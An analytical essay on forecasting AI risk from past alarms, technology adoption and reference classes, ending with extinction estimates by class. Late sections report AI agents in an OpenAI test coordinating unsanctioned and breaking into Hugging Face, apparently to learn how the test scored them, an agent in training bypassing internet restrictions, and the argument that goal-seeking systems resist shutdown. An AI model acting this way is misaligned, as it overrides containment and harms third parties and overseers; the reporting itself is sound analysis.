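Green and Armstrong used a method called structured analogies to forecast how alarm over global warming would turn out. In this method, researchers collect similar past cases, rate them and use the results to predict the new one. Green and Armstrong searched the literature and asked experts, including people worried about the climate, to name earlier alarms. Green (2011), in *The Global Warming Alarm*, reports that they received 71 suggestions and kept 26. To qualify, an alarm had to forecast a human catastrophe caused by people's effects on the physical environment. It also had to have endorsements from experts, politicians and the media, and a call from somebody for strong action.

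Armstrong, Green and Soon (2011), in *Research on Forecasting for the Manmade Global Warming Alarm*, report that none of the 26 forecasts was correct. Governments intervened in 23 cases, and the researchers rated the interventions harmful in 20 cases and effective in none. Armstrong presented the results to a committee of the US House of Representatives in March 2011. He recommended that the government stop funding climate research and repeal regulations based on global warming.

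The search was more open than most in these debates, because people on both sides could nominate cases. But Armstrong and Green rated all the cases themselves, and they called their findings preliminary. When Armstrong testified, they had published short descriptions of only nine alarms. They later described each of the 26 in a few lines in *Forecasting global climate change* (Green and Armstrong, 2014), so readers can now check them.

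Some warnings were clearly false alarms. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, but famines in that decade killed far fewer. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. blamed a mercury-based vaccine preservative for autism, but autism cases kept rising after manufacturers removed the preservative from childhood vaccines.

Other verdicts are badly wrong. Green and Armstrong write that no scientific evidence shows lead from car exhaust was harmful in practice. Joseph Annest and colleagues reported in 1983 that Americans' average blood lead level had fallen by 37% in four years as refiners used less lead in petrol. In 2005 Bruce Lanphear and colleagues pooled studies of 1,333 children and found that a rise in blood lead from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre was associated with a loss of about 4 IQ points. Green and Armstrong accept that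 asbestos gave some workers cancer but reject the forecasts of millions of deaths in the general population. They are right that small exposures carry small risks, but the World Health Organization attributes more than 200,000 deaths a year to workplace exposure alone, and some people fell ill after living near a mine or washing a worker's clothes.

CFCs reach the ozone layer intact because they do not dissolve in rain. The sea releases far more chlorine, which skeptics cite as one reason to dismiss the danger from CFCs, but that chlorine is in salt, which rain washes out of the air before it can rise that high. Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world without the international ban on CFCs and found in 2009 that it would have lost two thirds of its ozone by 2065.

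Several of these alarms combined more than one forecast, so whether an alarm counts as false depends on which forecast a researcher checks. Green and Armstrong list DDT as an alarm about cancer and blame the bans for millions of malaria deaths. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) also warned about birds. DDT did thin the eggshells of eagles and falcons, and both birds recovered after the United States banned it in 1972. That ban did not stop other countries from using DDT against malaria, though some donors discouraged it. Mad cow disease was a real danger, and its human form has killed 178 people in Britain, but the forecast of 10 million deaths that Green and Armstrong cite was far too high.

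Green and Armstrong also forecast that global temperatures would stay within 0.5°C of the 2013 average for the rest of the century. The year 2024 was about 0.6°C warmer than 2013, according to NASA's measurements.

### Gelman's check of two cases

In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), the statistician Andrew Gelman examined the two alarms on the list that he knew something about. One was that power lines cause childhood leukaemia. The other was about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground and can cause lung cancer.

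Armstrong and Green rated each forecast +1 if it was accurate, 0 if there was little or no effect, and −1 if events went the opposite way. They gave −1 to the forecasts about cancer from power lines and radon. Gelman thought power lines had no effect on cancer, which would be a 0. For radon, −1 would mean that breathing it prevents cancer, a view held by a small minority. Gelman, who had worked on radon in the 1990s, understood that it caused several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States.

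He also disputed that radon policy had been harmful. The US government advised people to test their homes and reduce high levels, and he thought most observers would say this saved lives at a reasonable cost. His complaint that the advice was hardly "substantial" intervention was weaker, because a commenter pointed out that the researchers had apparently written "substantive". Another commenter noticed that none of the 26 forecasts had received a +1.

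Gelman checked only two cases, but he chose them because he knew the subjects, not because the ratings looked wrong, so finding errors in both suggests there are many more. The entries on lead and CFCs confirm this. If none of the 26 forecasts was accurate, the rule of succession gives the next alarm a 1/28 chance, or about 4%, of being right. If asbestos, leaded petrol, CFCs, acid rain, second-hand smoke and radon count as correct warnings, the estimate rises to 7/28, or 25%. Both estimates treat the cases as independent, although three of the 26 are versions of the same forecast of overpopulation and famine.

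Gelman's broader objection was that radon and power lines could each harm only a limited number of people, while climate change might flood whole cities and much of Bangladesh. He was open to learning about large risks from small ones if researchers modeled the extrapolation explicitly. The same objection applies to using past food scares to argue against warnings about superintelligence.

### The European Environment Agency's warnings

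The European Environment Agency's first volume, in 2001, covered 14 hazards, including benzene, asbestos, collapsing fish stocks and a hormone drug given to pregnant women, according to Agriculture XPRT's *Late lessons from early warnings*. The agency's second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), added leaded petrol, tobacco and the mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan. Doctors there identified a new disease in 1956, but the government did not officially blame a chemical factory's waste until 1968.

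These histories are good evidence that governments can ignore a sound warning for decades. They don't show how often warnings are sound, because the agency mostly chose hazards now known to have done serious harm. The agency acknowledged the gap in its first volume. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, it had looked for false alarms at the time but found none strong enough to include.

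For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner searched for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares" and interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm and concluded that only four were. In 1971 American farmers planted extra maize because officials feared that a leaf blight would return, and in 1976 the US government vaccinated about 45 million people against a swine flu that never spread. The other two cases concerned saccharin, which regulators wrongly suspected of causing cancer in people, and the irradiation of food to kill germs.

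A case counted as a false alarm only if a government had acted on the warning and later evidence had shown with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, including acid rain. Green and Armstrong cite a US research programme as finding little environmental damage from acid rain, while Hansen and Tickner cite the same programme's 1996 report, which found harm to high mountain forests in the eastern United States. Hansen and Tickner thought the evidence was still uncertain for another third. Most of the rest were ruled out for other reasons, for example because no government had acted.

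Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with ignored warnings. The figure of 4 in 88 cannot support this, because it is the share of *claimed* false alarms that passed a demanding test, and nobody made a matching list of claimed true warnings and tested each of those as strictly. The test also required that a government had acted on the alarm, which makes sense in a study of over-regulation but excludes some famous errors. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues suggested a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. Many parents refused the vaccine before research refuted the link. Hansen and Tickner classify this as an "unregulated alarm", so it does not count against the reliability of warnings.

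The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of environmental regulation, attacked the review in an article published by Cambridge Network. It said that judging when there is "high confidence" was subjective, and that the undecided cases included power lines and genetically modified crops, where it saw little reason for continued doubt. It also listed MMR among the undecided cases, although Hansen and Tickner put it in a different group. The complaint about the undecided cases has since become stronger, because Hansen and Tickner left open whether mobile phones cause brain tumours, and a large review for the World Health Organization found no link in 2024.

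### Heeded and ignored warnings

When people act on a warning and nothing bad happens, the outcome alone doesn't show whether they prevented the harm or there was never any danger. The outcome is more informative when people ignore the warning or the harm occurs.

| | Serious harm followed | No serious harm followed |
|---|---|---|
| People ignored the warning | The warning was right (Minamata) | The warning was probably false (Ehrlich's famines) |
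| People heeded the warning | The danger was real, but the response was too late or too weak (mad cow disease) | The outcome does not settle it (the year 2000 problem, recombinant DNA) |

What happened after a warning doesn't always show whether it was right. If people ignored a warning and harm followed, the harm vindicates the warning only if it had the predicted cause. If they ignored it and no harm followed, it may be too early to judge. Asbestos, for example, can take forty years to cause cancer. The lack of harm is also only weak evidence against a warning of a 5% chance of danger. If people heeded a warning and harm followed, the precaution may have caused the harm. The 1976 swine flu vaccine caused several hundred cases of a paralysing nerve disorder, but those cases don't show whether swine flu itself was dangerous. Since most of the world took no precautions and still had no pandemic,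 the warning was probably false.

Governments acted in 23 of Green and Armstrong's 26 cases, so the absence of harm would not by itself show whether most of those alarms were false. Green and Armstrong also required that politicians and the media had endorsed an alarm, which tends to exclude ignored warnings that proved right, such as Minamata in its early years. Hansen and Tickner required that a government had acted, which excludes ignored warnings that proved false. In both studies, the excluded cases would have counted against the conclusion.

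Effective precautions make warnings look less reliable than they were. In a hypothetical example, experts issue 100 warnings, of which 40 are right, and governments act on 80% of both the right and the wrong ones. If those actions always work, they prevent 32 of the 40 disasters. Someone who looks back sees 8 disasters and 92 quiet outcomes, and may conclude that only 8% of the warnings were right.

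She would do better to count only the 20 warnings that governments ignored. Eight of those, or 40%, ended in disaster. Governments are more likely to act on a warning with good evidence behind it, so this figure probably understates how often warnings in general are right.

### The year 2000 problem

Many early programmers saved memory by storing only the last two digits of the year, so a computer might treat 2000 as 1900. In the 1990s engineers warned that this could disrupt banks, power grids and aircraft. Companies and governments spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs worldwide, about $100 billion of it in the United States. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded the danger had been a myth. The European Environment Agency had suggested studying the episode as a possible false alarm, edie reported.

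Some of the danger from the Y2K bug was real. When Chrysler tested one of its car plants by setting the clocks forward, the security system locked and nobody could get out. Some faults also survived the repairs. A computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the Y2K spending had been unnecessary, because countries such as Italy and South Korea had done far less and also had few problems. Many small businesses and schools in richer countries had made little preparation too. Their experience is better evidence that the danger was mild than America's, because America had repaired many of its systems. Suppose an observer thinks the danger was equally likely to have been severe or mild. In a country that repaired its systems, she might expect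 few problems with probability 0.90 if the danger was severe and 0.99 if it was mild. Seeing few problems there would raise her confidence that the danger was mild only from 50% to 52%. In a country that made no repairs, the probabilities might be 0.20 and 0.95, and seeing few problems would raise her confidence to 83%.

However, the countries that spent little had not really ignored the warning. They used software that American companies had already corrected, and those that started late could learn from earlier work. Some also depended less on computers. The comparison suggests that companies and governments could have left many minor systems alone and repaired only those that failed. It is much weaker evidence that the largest banks could have done the same, because every large bank had made repairs.

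### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it inside bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into bacteria related to those that live in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg postponed the experiment, and in July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on the riskiest kinds of work. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied with the request.

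About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA experiments could resume with precautions matched to the likely danger, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into detailed rules in 1976 and began to relax them a few years later.

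No epidemic followed, but that alone would leave the case as unsettled as the year 2000 problem. Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues also tested the danger directly by putting DNA from a virus that causes tumours in mice into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. They reported in 1979 that the viral DNA carried in this way was far less likely to infect the animals than the virus itself. After the rules were relaxed, thousands of laboratories did experiments that had once been restricted, without the harm people had feared. For those experiments, the warning now looks mistaken. The most dangerous kinds of experiment are still under strict control, so the lack of harm is weaker evidence about their risks.

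James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, later regretted it. Yet the pause was reasonable given what people knew at the time, and it delayed a limited set of experiments by a year or two. A precaution that would prevent a disaster is worth taking if the chance of the disaster, multiplied by the damage, is greater than the burden of the precaution. Even at Green and Armstrong's rate of 1 in 28, a precaution is worth taking if the damage would be more than 28 times the burden. The estimate of the chance has to come from evidence about the particular danger, because otherwise people could justify any precaution by imagining a large enough harm.

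### Tobacco, oil and AI

Tobacco and oil companies had research that confirmed a danger while they told the public that the science was uncertain. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses this history to discuss what government should require of AI companies. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had asked for expert advice on AI in September 2024, the month he vetoed a bill to regulate the most advanced AI models.

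A 1954 study by the American Cancer Society found that smokers had a 52% higher death rate. Tobacco companies privately funded research that confirmed the harm and publicly supported organisations that called for more studies. When the United States first required a warning on cigarette packets in 1966, the companies lobbied for a single mild line. They also opposed a South Dakota proposal for a skull and crossbones. Weak federal rules then overrode stronger state efforts. A 1998 legal settlement required the companies to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years.

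The oil case is similar. In 1968 a report for the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that ExxonMobil's scientists later predicted warming fairly accurately, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. In 1980 the institute published an optimistic booklet about fossil fuels, six months after an engineer told its private task force that climate change could halt world economic growth. Because these scientists worked for companies with strong reason to hope the warning was false, their findings are especially good evidence against Green and Armstrong's verdict on global warming.

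Bommasani and colleagues infer from these cases that AI companies should disclose what they know about the risks of their systems, that independent experts should be able to check it, and that employees who report dangers should be protected. They use the cases to illustrate how a company can come to hide risks when it knows more than the public and would lose money if the public found out. The cases cannot show how often companies hide evidence of danger, because lawsuits brought many of the tobacco documents to light, and people seldom sue a company whose private research found its product safe.

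The same report says it is not suggesting that AI companies have the motives of tobacco or oil companies, and notes that many AI companies have called for transparency and published safety policies. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have reported that their own models might soon help people make biological weapons, which is nearly the opposite of what tobacco companies did. Companies would face a harder test of their openness if a disclosure meant losing a major product, and tobacco companies failed that test.

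Bommasani and colleagues also cite pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts as rules that worked without ruining an industry. They point out that a government can enforce these within its borders, as it largely can with tobacco, while computing crosses borders easily. A seat belt also protects the person who wears it, and a smoker who reads a warning can stop smoking. Someone who learns that an AI system is dangerous benefits much less, because she can refuse to use it and still be harmed by other people's use.

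## Electricity, industry and the claim that AI is different

The track-record argument is stronger when it explains why past technologies turned out tolerably, rather than only counting how many did. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor offer the explanation that powerful inventions change society slowly, so people have time to notice problems and deal with them. They predict that AI will transform the economy over decades. They call electricity and the internet "normal" too, so the word does not mean minor. They reject the picture of AI as a separate species, and they think superintelligence, as usually described, is an incoherent idea.

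### Four steps from a discovery to a changed economy

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) divides AI's path into four steps. First, researchers improve models. Second, companies build products on the models, since people seldom use a bare model. Third, individuals and firms try the products. Fourth, and much later, they reorganise their work, training and laws around them. In software, better models led to coding agents, which write and test programs, and programmers are still learning to use them well. Narayanan thinks the last step has not really started even in software, and he expects it to take decades.

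In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say they think AI's benefits and risks arise when people put a system to use, which gives companies, courts and governments many chances to step in. Their view does not depend on AI progress slowing down, because a hospital does not rewrite its procedures whenever a better model is released. They also say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it.

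They also distinguish access to a product from using it for something important. Almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users tried one on any given day. Most American doctors in one survey used AI, but often to transcribe their notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. According to *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

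Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the 2020 essay on the conquistadors, also supplied some evidence for this view. In 2021 he predicted what AI would be like in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor found his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but his predictions about society mostly wrong, and they report that he conceded the second point.

### How factories took up electricity

Narayanan's main example is the American factory. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned iron shafts under the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a single breakdown could stop a whole room. Machines had to stand in rows along the shafts, regardless of the order of the work.

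*Historical perspective on the value of electricity in American manufacturing* describes how factories changed in three stages between 1880 and 1930. Owners first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts that drove the machines. Next they divided the machines into groups, each with a shorter shaft and a smaller motor. Finally they gave every machine its own motor and removed the shafts. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, argues that the energy savings mattered less than the extra output factories got from the same labour and capital. Without shafts, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work and run cranes overhead.

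The horsepower figures in the table come from Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*, and the percentages are calculated from them.

| Year | Total power in US factories (million horsepower) | Share delivered by electric motors | Share of the motors' power that factories bought from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 9.8 | 5% | 37% |
| 1909 | 18.1 | 25% | 36% |
| 1919 | 28.4 | 55% | 57% |
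| 1929 | 41.1 | 82% | 64% |

Electric motors' share of factory power rose from 5% to just over half in twenty years. Counting from 1882, when Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York, it took 37 years to reach half, close to the 40 that Narayanan cites. The economists Atkeson and Kehoe (2001) warn in *The Transition to a New Economy After the Second Industrial Revolution* that such figures depend heavily on the starting date.

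Productivity rose slowly too. Atkeson and Kehoe report that output per hour in American manufacturing grew by 1.6% a year from 1869 to 1899, 2.6% from 1899 to 1929, and 3.3% from 1949 to 1969. Output per hour doubles in about 44 years at the first rate and about 21 years at the last.

Owners had sensible reasons to wait. A working steam factory still made money, and the full benefit of electricity required a new one. Some expected better motors soon. Managers also needed years to learn how to run the new layout, and much of what they learned was of little use to other companies. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) follows individual plants in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926. It finds that many manufacturers did not electrify even though the gains were large, and points to shortages of finance and infrastructure.

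### Which of these delays AI would meet

Narayanan and Kapoor use electrification to illustrate how a new technology's effects can be delayed, so the example's value as evidence about AI depends on whether AI would meet the same delays.

Atkeson and Kehoe built a mathematical model of the change in which two features caused nearly all of the delay. Manufacturers could adopt the new technology only by building new plants, and switching meant losing much of the skill they had accumulated with the old one. When Atkeson and Kehoe removed either feature, the transition became almost immediate.

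The need for new plants applies much less to AI, because people can use a new AI system on computers they already own. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that developers can now release a product to hundreds of millions of people at once, but they think this makes adoption only slightly faster. Their argument about accumulated skill is stronger. A law firm or a hospital relies on habits and unwritten knowledge that took years to build up, and its managers will hesitate to discard them for a tool that may be out of date next year. If the model is right, AI should spread faster than electric motors did, but it should still take time.

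Some delays also arise outside the firm. Narayanan points out that testing a new medical treatment can take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients, and a better model would not remove the need to wait and see whether patients recover. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks.

These delays hold back good uses more than bad ones. Someone who wants to cause harm may not need anyone's cooperation, whereas a drug company needs that of regulators, doctors and patients. The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three weeks after the first test, without having to wait for anything like the redesign of factories that electrification required. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their arguments about the economy and about safety are largely separate, and that a reader can accept one and doubt the other. Their safety argument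 is that people can keep AI systems under control without first giving them the right goals. The history of electrification does not bear on that argument, because electric motors have no goals.

### What electric motors could not do

People who expect AI to break the pattern, such as Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, can accept nearly all of this history. In *Import AI 458* (2026), Clark writes of a class of technology that "has never existed before" and that he thinks could arrive within two years. He adds that slowing down would probably be good if the world could do it together. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others, goes further. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) says it predicts AI agents that are better than people at virtually every task within two years.

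Those who claim AI is different argue first that it might replace human judgement in general. Electricity replaced muscle and steam, but people still had to work out where the machines should go. An AI system that could plan a new layout, retrain the staff and write the software to connect the old equipment would speed up the steps that made electrification slow. This is the best reason to doubt that the delay will recur. Narayanan replies that in software, writing code was only about a third of the work, and that deciding what to build and taking responsibility for it have not become faster.

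AI might also improve its own successors, which electric motors never did. AI companies already use their models to build the next ones. Narayanan thinks people use the term "recursive self-improvement" for very different things. It could mean a system that tries thousands of small changes and keeps those that work, or one that replaces the creativity of every AI researcher. He expects the first to come sooner, because a computer can check speed and efficiency automatically but has no good test for creativity. In a footnote to their 2025 guide, he and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

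The remaining difference is that AI systems can pursue goals. A fuse protects a house partly because electric current has no goals and so will not work out a way around it. Russell argues that a system pursuing a goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, and this problem has no counterpart in the history of electricity.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, another author of *AI 2027*, answered that evolution never selected our ancestors for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think people are anywhere near the best possible. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability depends more on tools and training than on biology, and that people will have AI among their tools. That is a good answer as long as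 a person with an AI system does better than the system alone. In chess, a person and a computer together once played better than the computer alone, but the best programs now gain little or nothing from human help.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens (2026) suspects that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay remains popular mostly "because people would like it to be true", and she includes herself among them. She may be right about why it is popular, but the essay could still be correct.

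### Whether the claim could turn out false

Some critics think that "AI is different" is too easy to say. Its proponents can answer any precedent by saying that a superintelligence is outside the reference class, and any obstacle by saying that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way round it. Since nobody has described the system in detail, they can suppose that it differs from past cases in whatever way their argument requires. Evidence from today's models cannot count against the claim either, because the claim is about later ones. These critics add that historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, so predictions about a machine that does not exist deserve much less confidence.

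Those who defend the claim that AI is different answer that history cannot settle a question about a new mechanism. Records of past technologies are a reasonable guide to how fast firms will adopt AI. But nobody developed electricity, television or the telephone to do all mental work, so the fact that they didn't do it tells us little about whether AI could.

Both points are right, and the history of the atomic bomb shows how they are compatible. Until 1945 no single bomb had destroyed a city, and a sceptic who relied on that record would have been wrong. But the physicists who disagreed explained why uranium was different rather than just asserting it. They named the mechanism, a chain reaction, and said what it required. A reactor in Chicago sustained one in December 1942, so the sceptic could have changed her mind two and a half years before Hiroshima.

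Someone who claims that "this time is different" can make the claim testable by identifying a step that slowed earlier technologies, explaining how AI removes it, and stating what people should be able to measure by what date. For example, one could predict that by the end of 2028 large companies will reorganise whole departments around AI agents within a year of buying them, with the agents doing most of the planning. If companies still needed five years and many consultants, the claim would have failed. The prediction doesn't cover superintelligence, but it tests one of the reasons for expecting a sudden change.

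Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, proposes five signs that AI has left the normal pattern:

- Simple trends stop predicting how well models perform.
- Systems materially improve their own training without human oversight.
- Harm grows faster than audits and incident reports can reduce it.
- Computing power, energy and data cease to be limits.
- Changes overwhelm schools, courts and labour markets within months, where a normal technology would give them years to adapt.

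Only the last has even a rough threshold. The first could mislead, because abilities that double every few months are predictable but could still become extreme.

Makrehchi also says that history contains no true singularities, because societies eventually absorbed even the greatest shocks into new institutions. One of his examples is the exchange of crops, animals and diseases that followed 1492. Epidemics wiped out many peoples in the Americas before they could build new institutions, so his conclusion applies only to the societies that survived.

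The continuity view is also hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis "almost tautological", and Narayanan now says it holds "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, so even a sudden change might not refute it. Their predictions about forecasting and persuasion are more useful because they could turn out to be wrong.

### Old predictions of runaway progress

People were forecasting sudden, limitless progress long before modern AI. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the idea to the historian Henry Adams, who noticed in 1904 that coal output kept doubling. Adams concluded that all technology accelerates according to a law, and that by 2025 or sooner progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity". In 1983 the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge declared a technological singularity inevitable, but said nobody could yet predict how it would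 come about. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later argued that each technology levels off but the next one takes over, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating.

Kurzweil's chief opponent, Theodore Modis, holds that all such growth eventually follows an S-curve, which rises quickly and then flattens. The two positions are hard to tell apart early on. On the standard S-curve, a quantity *x* with a ceiling *L* grows at the rate

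k(1 − x/L),

where *k* is its initial growth rate. When *x* is 5, it grows at 95% of *k* if the ceiling is 100 and at 99.5% of *k* if the ceiling is 1,000. Few measurements of technology are precise enough to reveal that difference, so the early data say almost nothing about where the curve will flatten. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to settle at around 72% of people. About 92% of Americans now use the internet.

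Fisher and Severini conclude that the dispute over AI's future depends largely on beliefs about history, which technical expertise cannot settle. They think people who call a transformation inevitable have the heavier burden of proof, and that such talk encourages companies and governments to race for it. The failed forecasts of Adams and Modis are evidence against fitting one curve to the whole of history, but weaker evidence against a forecast for the next two or three years based on measurements of AI itself.

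Fisher and Severini also cite economists who found that research productivity has been halving about every 13 years. At that rate, the world must double its research effort every 13 years just to keep progress steady. This is usually a reason to expect progress to slow, but if AI systems can do research, they could supply the extra effort.

### The evidence to late 2026

The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census survey results reported in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026). That is about six percentage points a year, while the electric share of factory power rose by two or three. The comparison exaggerates how much faster AI is spreading, because a firm that uses a chatbot once a week counts as a user, whereas the factory figures measure how much of the work electricity did.

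Narayanan and Kapoor expected this kind of gradual adoption. It would hardly have surprised their opponents either, because they expect sudden change only after AI systems have taken over AI research. The survey's result is nearly as likely under one view as under the other, so it is weak evidence for either.

Abilities have grown much faster. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. For GPT-4, released in March 2023, that was about 3.5 minutes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) puts Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the longest METR's tests can reliably measure. *AI 2027* had counted on rapid growth, while Narayanan and Kapoor had said that their view did not depend on it. METR's measure also allows a model to fail half the time.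 Narayanan's own team found that the accuracy of leading models rose sharply over about two years while their reliability improved by only 5 to 10 percentage points, which helps explain why firms hesitate to leave them unsupervised.

The prediction about persuasion now looks doubtful. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI systems beat champion debaters at changing people's minds and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity is not quite acting against one's own interests, so the prediction has not clearly failed. But it rested on the idea that trained people are already close to the limit of persuasion, which is hard to reconcile with this result.

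The evidence on AI self-improvement is mixed. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make that estimate. In an independent test, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two questions that researchers had already answered in unpublished work (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, July 2026). The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who knew the problems rejected both results. This is roughly what Narayanan would predict, since engineering is easier to check than judgement. In 2025 he and Kapoor said the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. By July 2026 he called it achievable in the lab, though without the sudden effects that others expect.

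The attack on Hugging Face is harder to reconcile with the continuity view. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 AI agents that it believed it had isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had authorised, and about 700 of them joined in breaking into Hugging Face. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them.

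Researchers who worry about AI systems' goals had long predicted that a capable system would pursue its objective in ways its makers never intended. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that controlling AI systems without aligning their goals does not "even seem particularly hard". They had also said that risks arise when people deploy AI. But OpenAI had not deployed these agents for this purpose, and the harm reached another company during a test.

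Defenders of the continuity view can fairly point out that OpenAI contained the agents, outside investigators published what had happened, and the company paused part of its training, as one would hope after an industrial accident. These responses did not prevent another lapse. Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training got past OpenAI's internet restrictions on 20 September. The July attack also fits poorly with an argument that relies on slow change, because it lasted only from 11 to 13 July and OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

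## Forecasts built from past cases

People who call AI a normal technology and people who compare it to the arrival of humans among other animals each rely on a single reference class. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zachary Freitas-Groff used several. He collected dozens of estimates, sorted them into six classes, and used each class to estimate how likely AI systems more capable than people were to cause human extinction by about 2070, and what share of the world's resources they would come to control. He called the work rough and offered it as a starting point for people to adjust.

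### Five estimates of extinction

Five of the classes gave a chance of extinction within fifty years.

| Reference class | Lowest and highest estimate | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Reason for using it | Reason for doubting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more capable species | 0 to 67% | 6.7% | 0.52% | Most arguments about AI risk concern intelligence in general, so they should also hold for animals | Animals may die out for reasons that have no counterpart in AI |
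| Other proposed causes of human extinction | 0 to 0.056% | 0.0054% | 0.00037% | AI is also something that people argue could end humanity | AI can pursue goals, and an asteroid cannot |
| Earlier inventions that looked threatening | 0.61% to 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% | AI is most obviously an invention | Deciding which inventions looked threatening is subjective |
| Existing AI systems | 0 to 0.104% | 0.072% | 0.139% | Future systems may resemble present ones | Very few incidents have killed anyone |
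| Defective products | Almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% | 0.065% | Good data exist | A faulty car is very unlike an AI system with the wrong goals |

The arithmetic mean for the species class is more than a thousand times the mean for other proposed causes of extinction, which include asteroids, supernovas, climate change and biological weapons. The highest figure in this second class, 0.056%, comes from researchers who fitted a curve to the death tolls of past biological attacks and extended it to eight billion deaths. The lowest is the chance that the vacuum of space will collapse, which physicists put at no more than 1 in 10^660 a year. Freitas-Groff thought the figures in this class were probably too low for AI, because killing everyone by accident is hard and a system with goals might do it on purpose. He also thought they could be too high, because scientists have examined these threats and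 found that they could plausibly kill everyone, while the case for AI extinction rests more on argument.

For the species class, he began with the estimate that half of all large animal species died out soon after people arrived. But humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and as far as he knew, none of the others had wiped out a species. If a newly capable species is equally likely to resemble any of the eight, the figure falls to 6.25%. Dividing 50% by the 450 species of primate instead gives 0.11%. He kept all three figures. The division avoids treating humans as typical of intelligent animals, but it is hard to defend for a superintelligence, which by definition would not be a typical primate.

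Freitas-Groff also had to scale thousands of years of human history to fifty years of AI. He gave half the weight to the assumption that AI would work as slowly as a biological species and so cause practically no extinctions in that time. He gave the other half to the assumption that AI would do as much in fifty years as humans had done in their whole history, based on the number of computations each performs. This weighting alone halves the figures taken from human history.

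His estimate from earlier inventions uses a relative of Laplace's rule. After *s* extinctions in *n* inventions, it puts the chance for the next one at

(s + 1/2)/(n + 1).

Unlike Laplace's rule, the Jeffreys prior starts by treating probabilities near 0 or 1 as more likely than those near 1/2. Freitas-Groff counted about nine kinds of invention that could once have looked like a threat to humanity. None caused extinction, so the Jeffreys prior gives an extinction risk of 0.5/10, or 5%, while Laplace's rule would give 1/11, or 9%. When he counted the same history as about 80 separate inventions instead of nine kinds, the 5% estimate fell to 0.6%.

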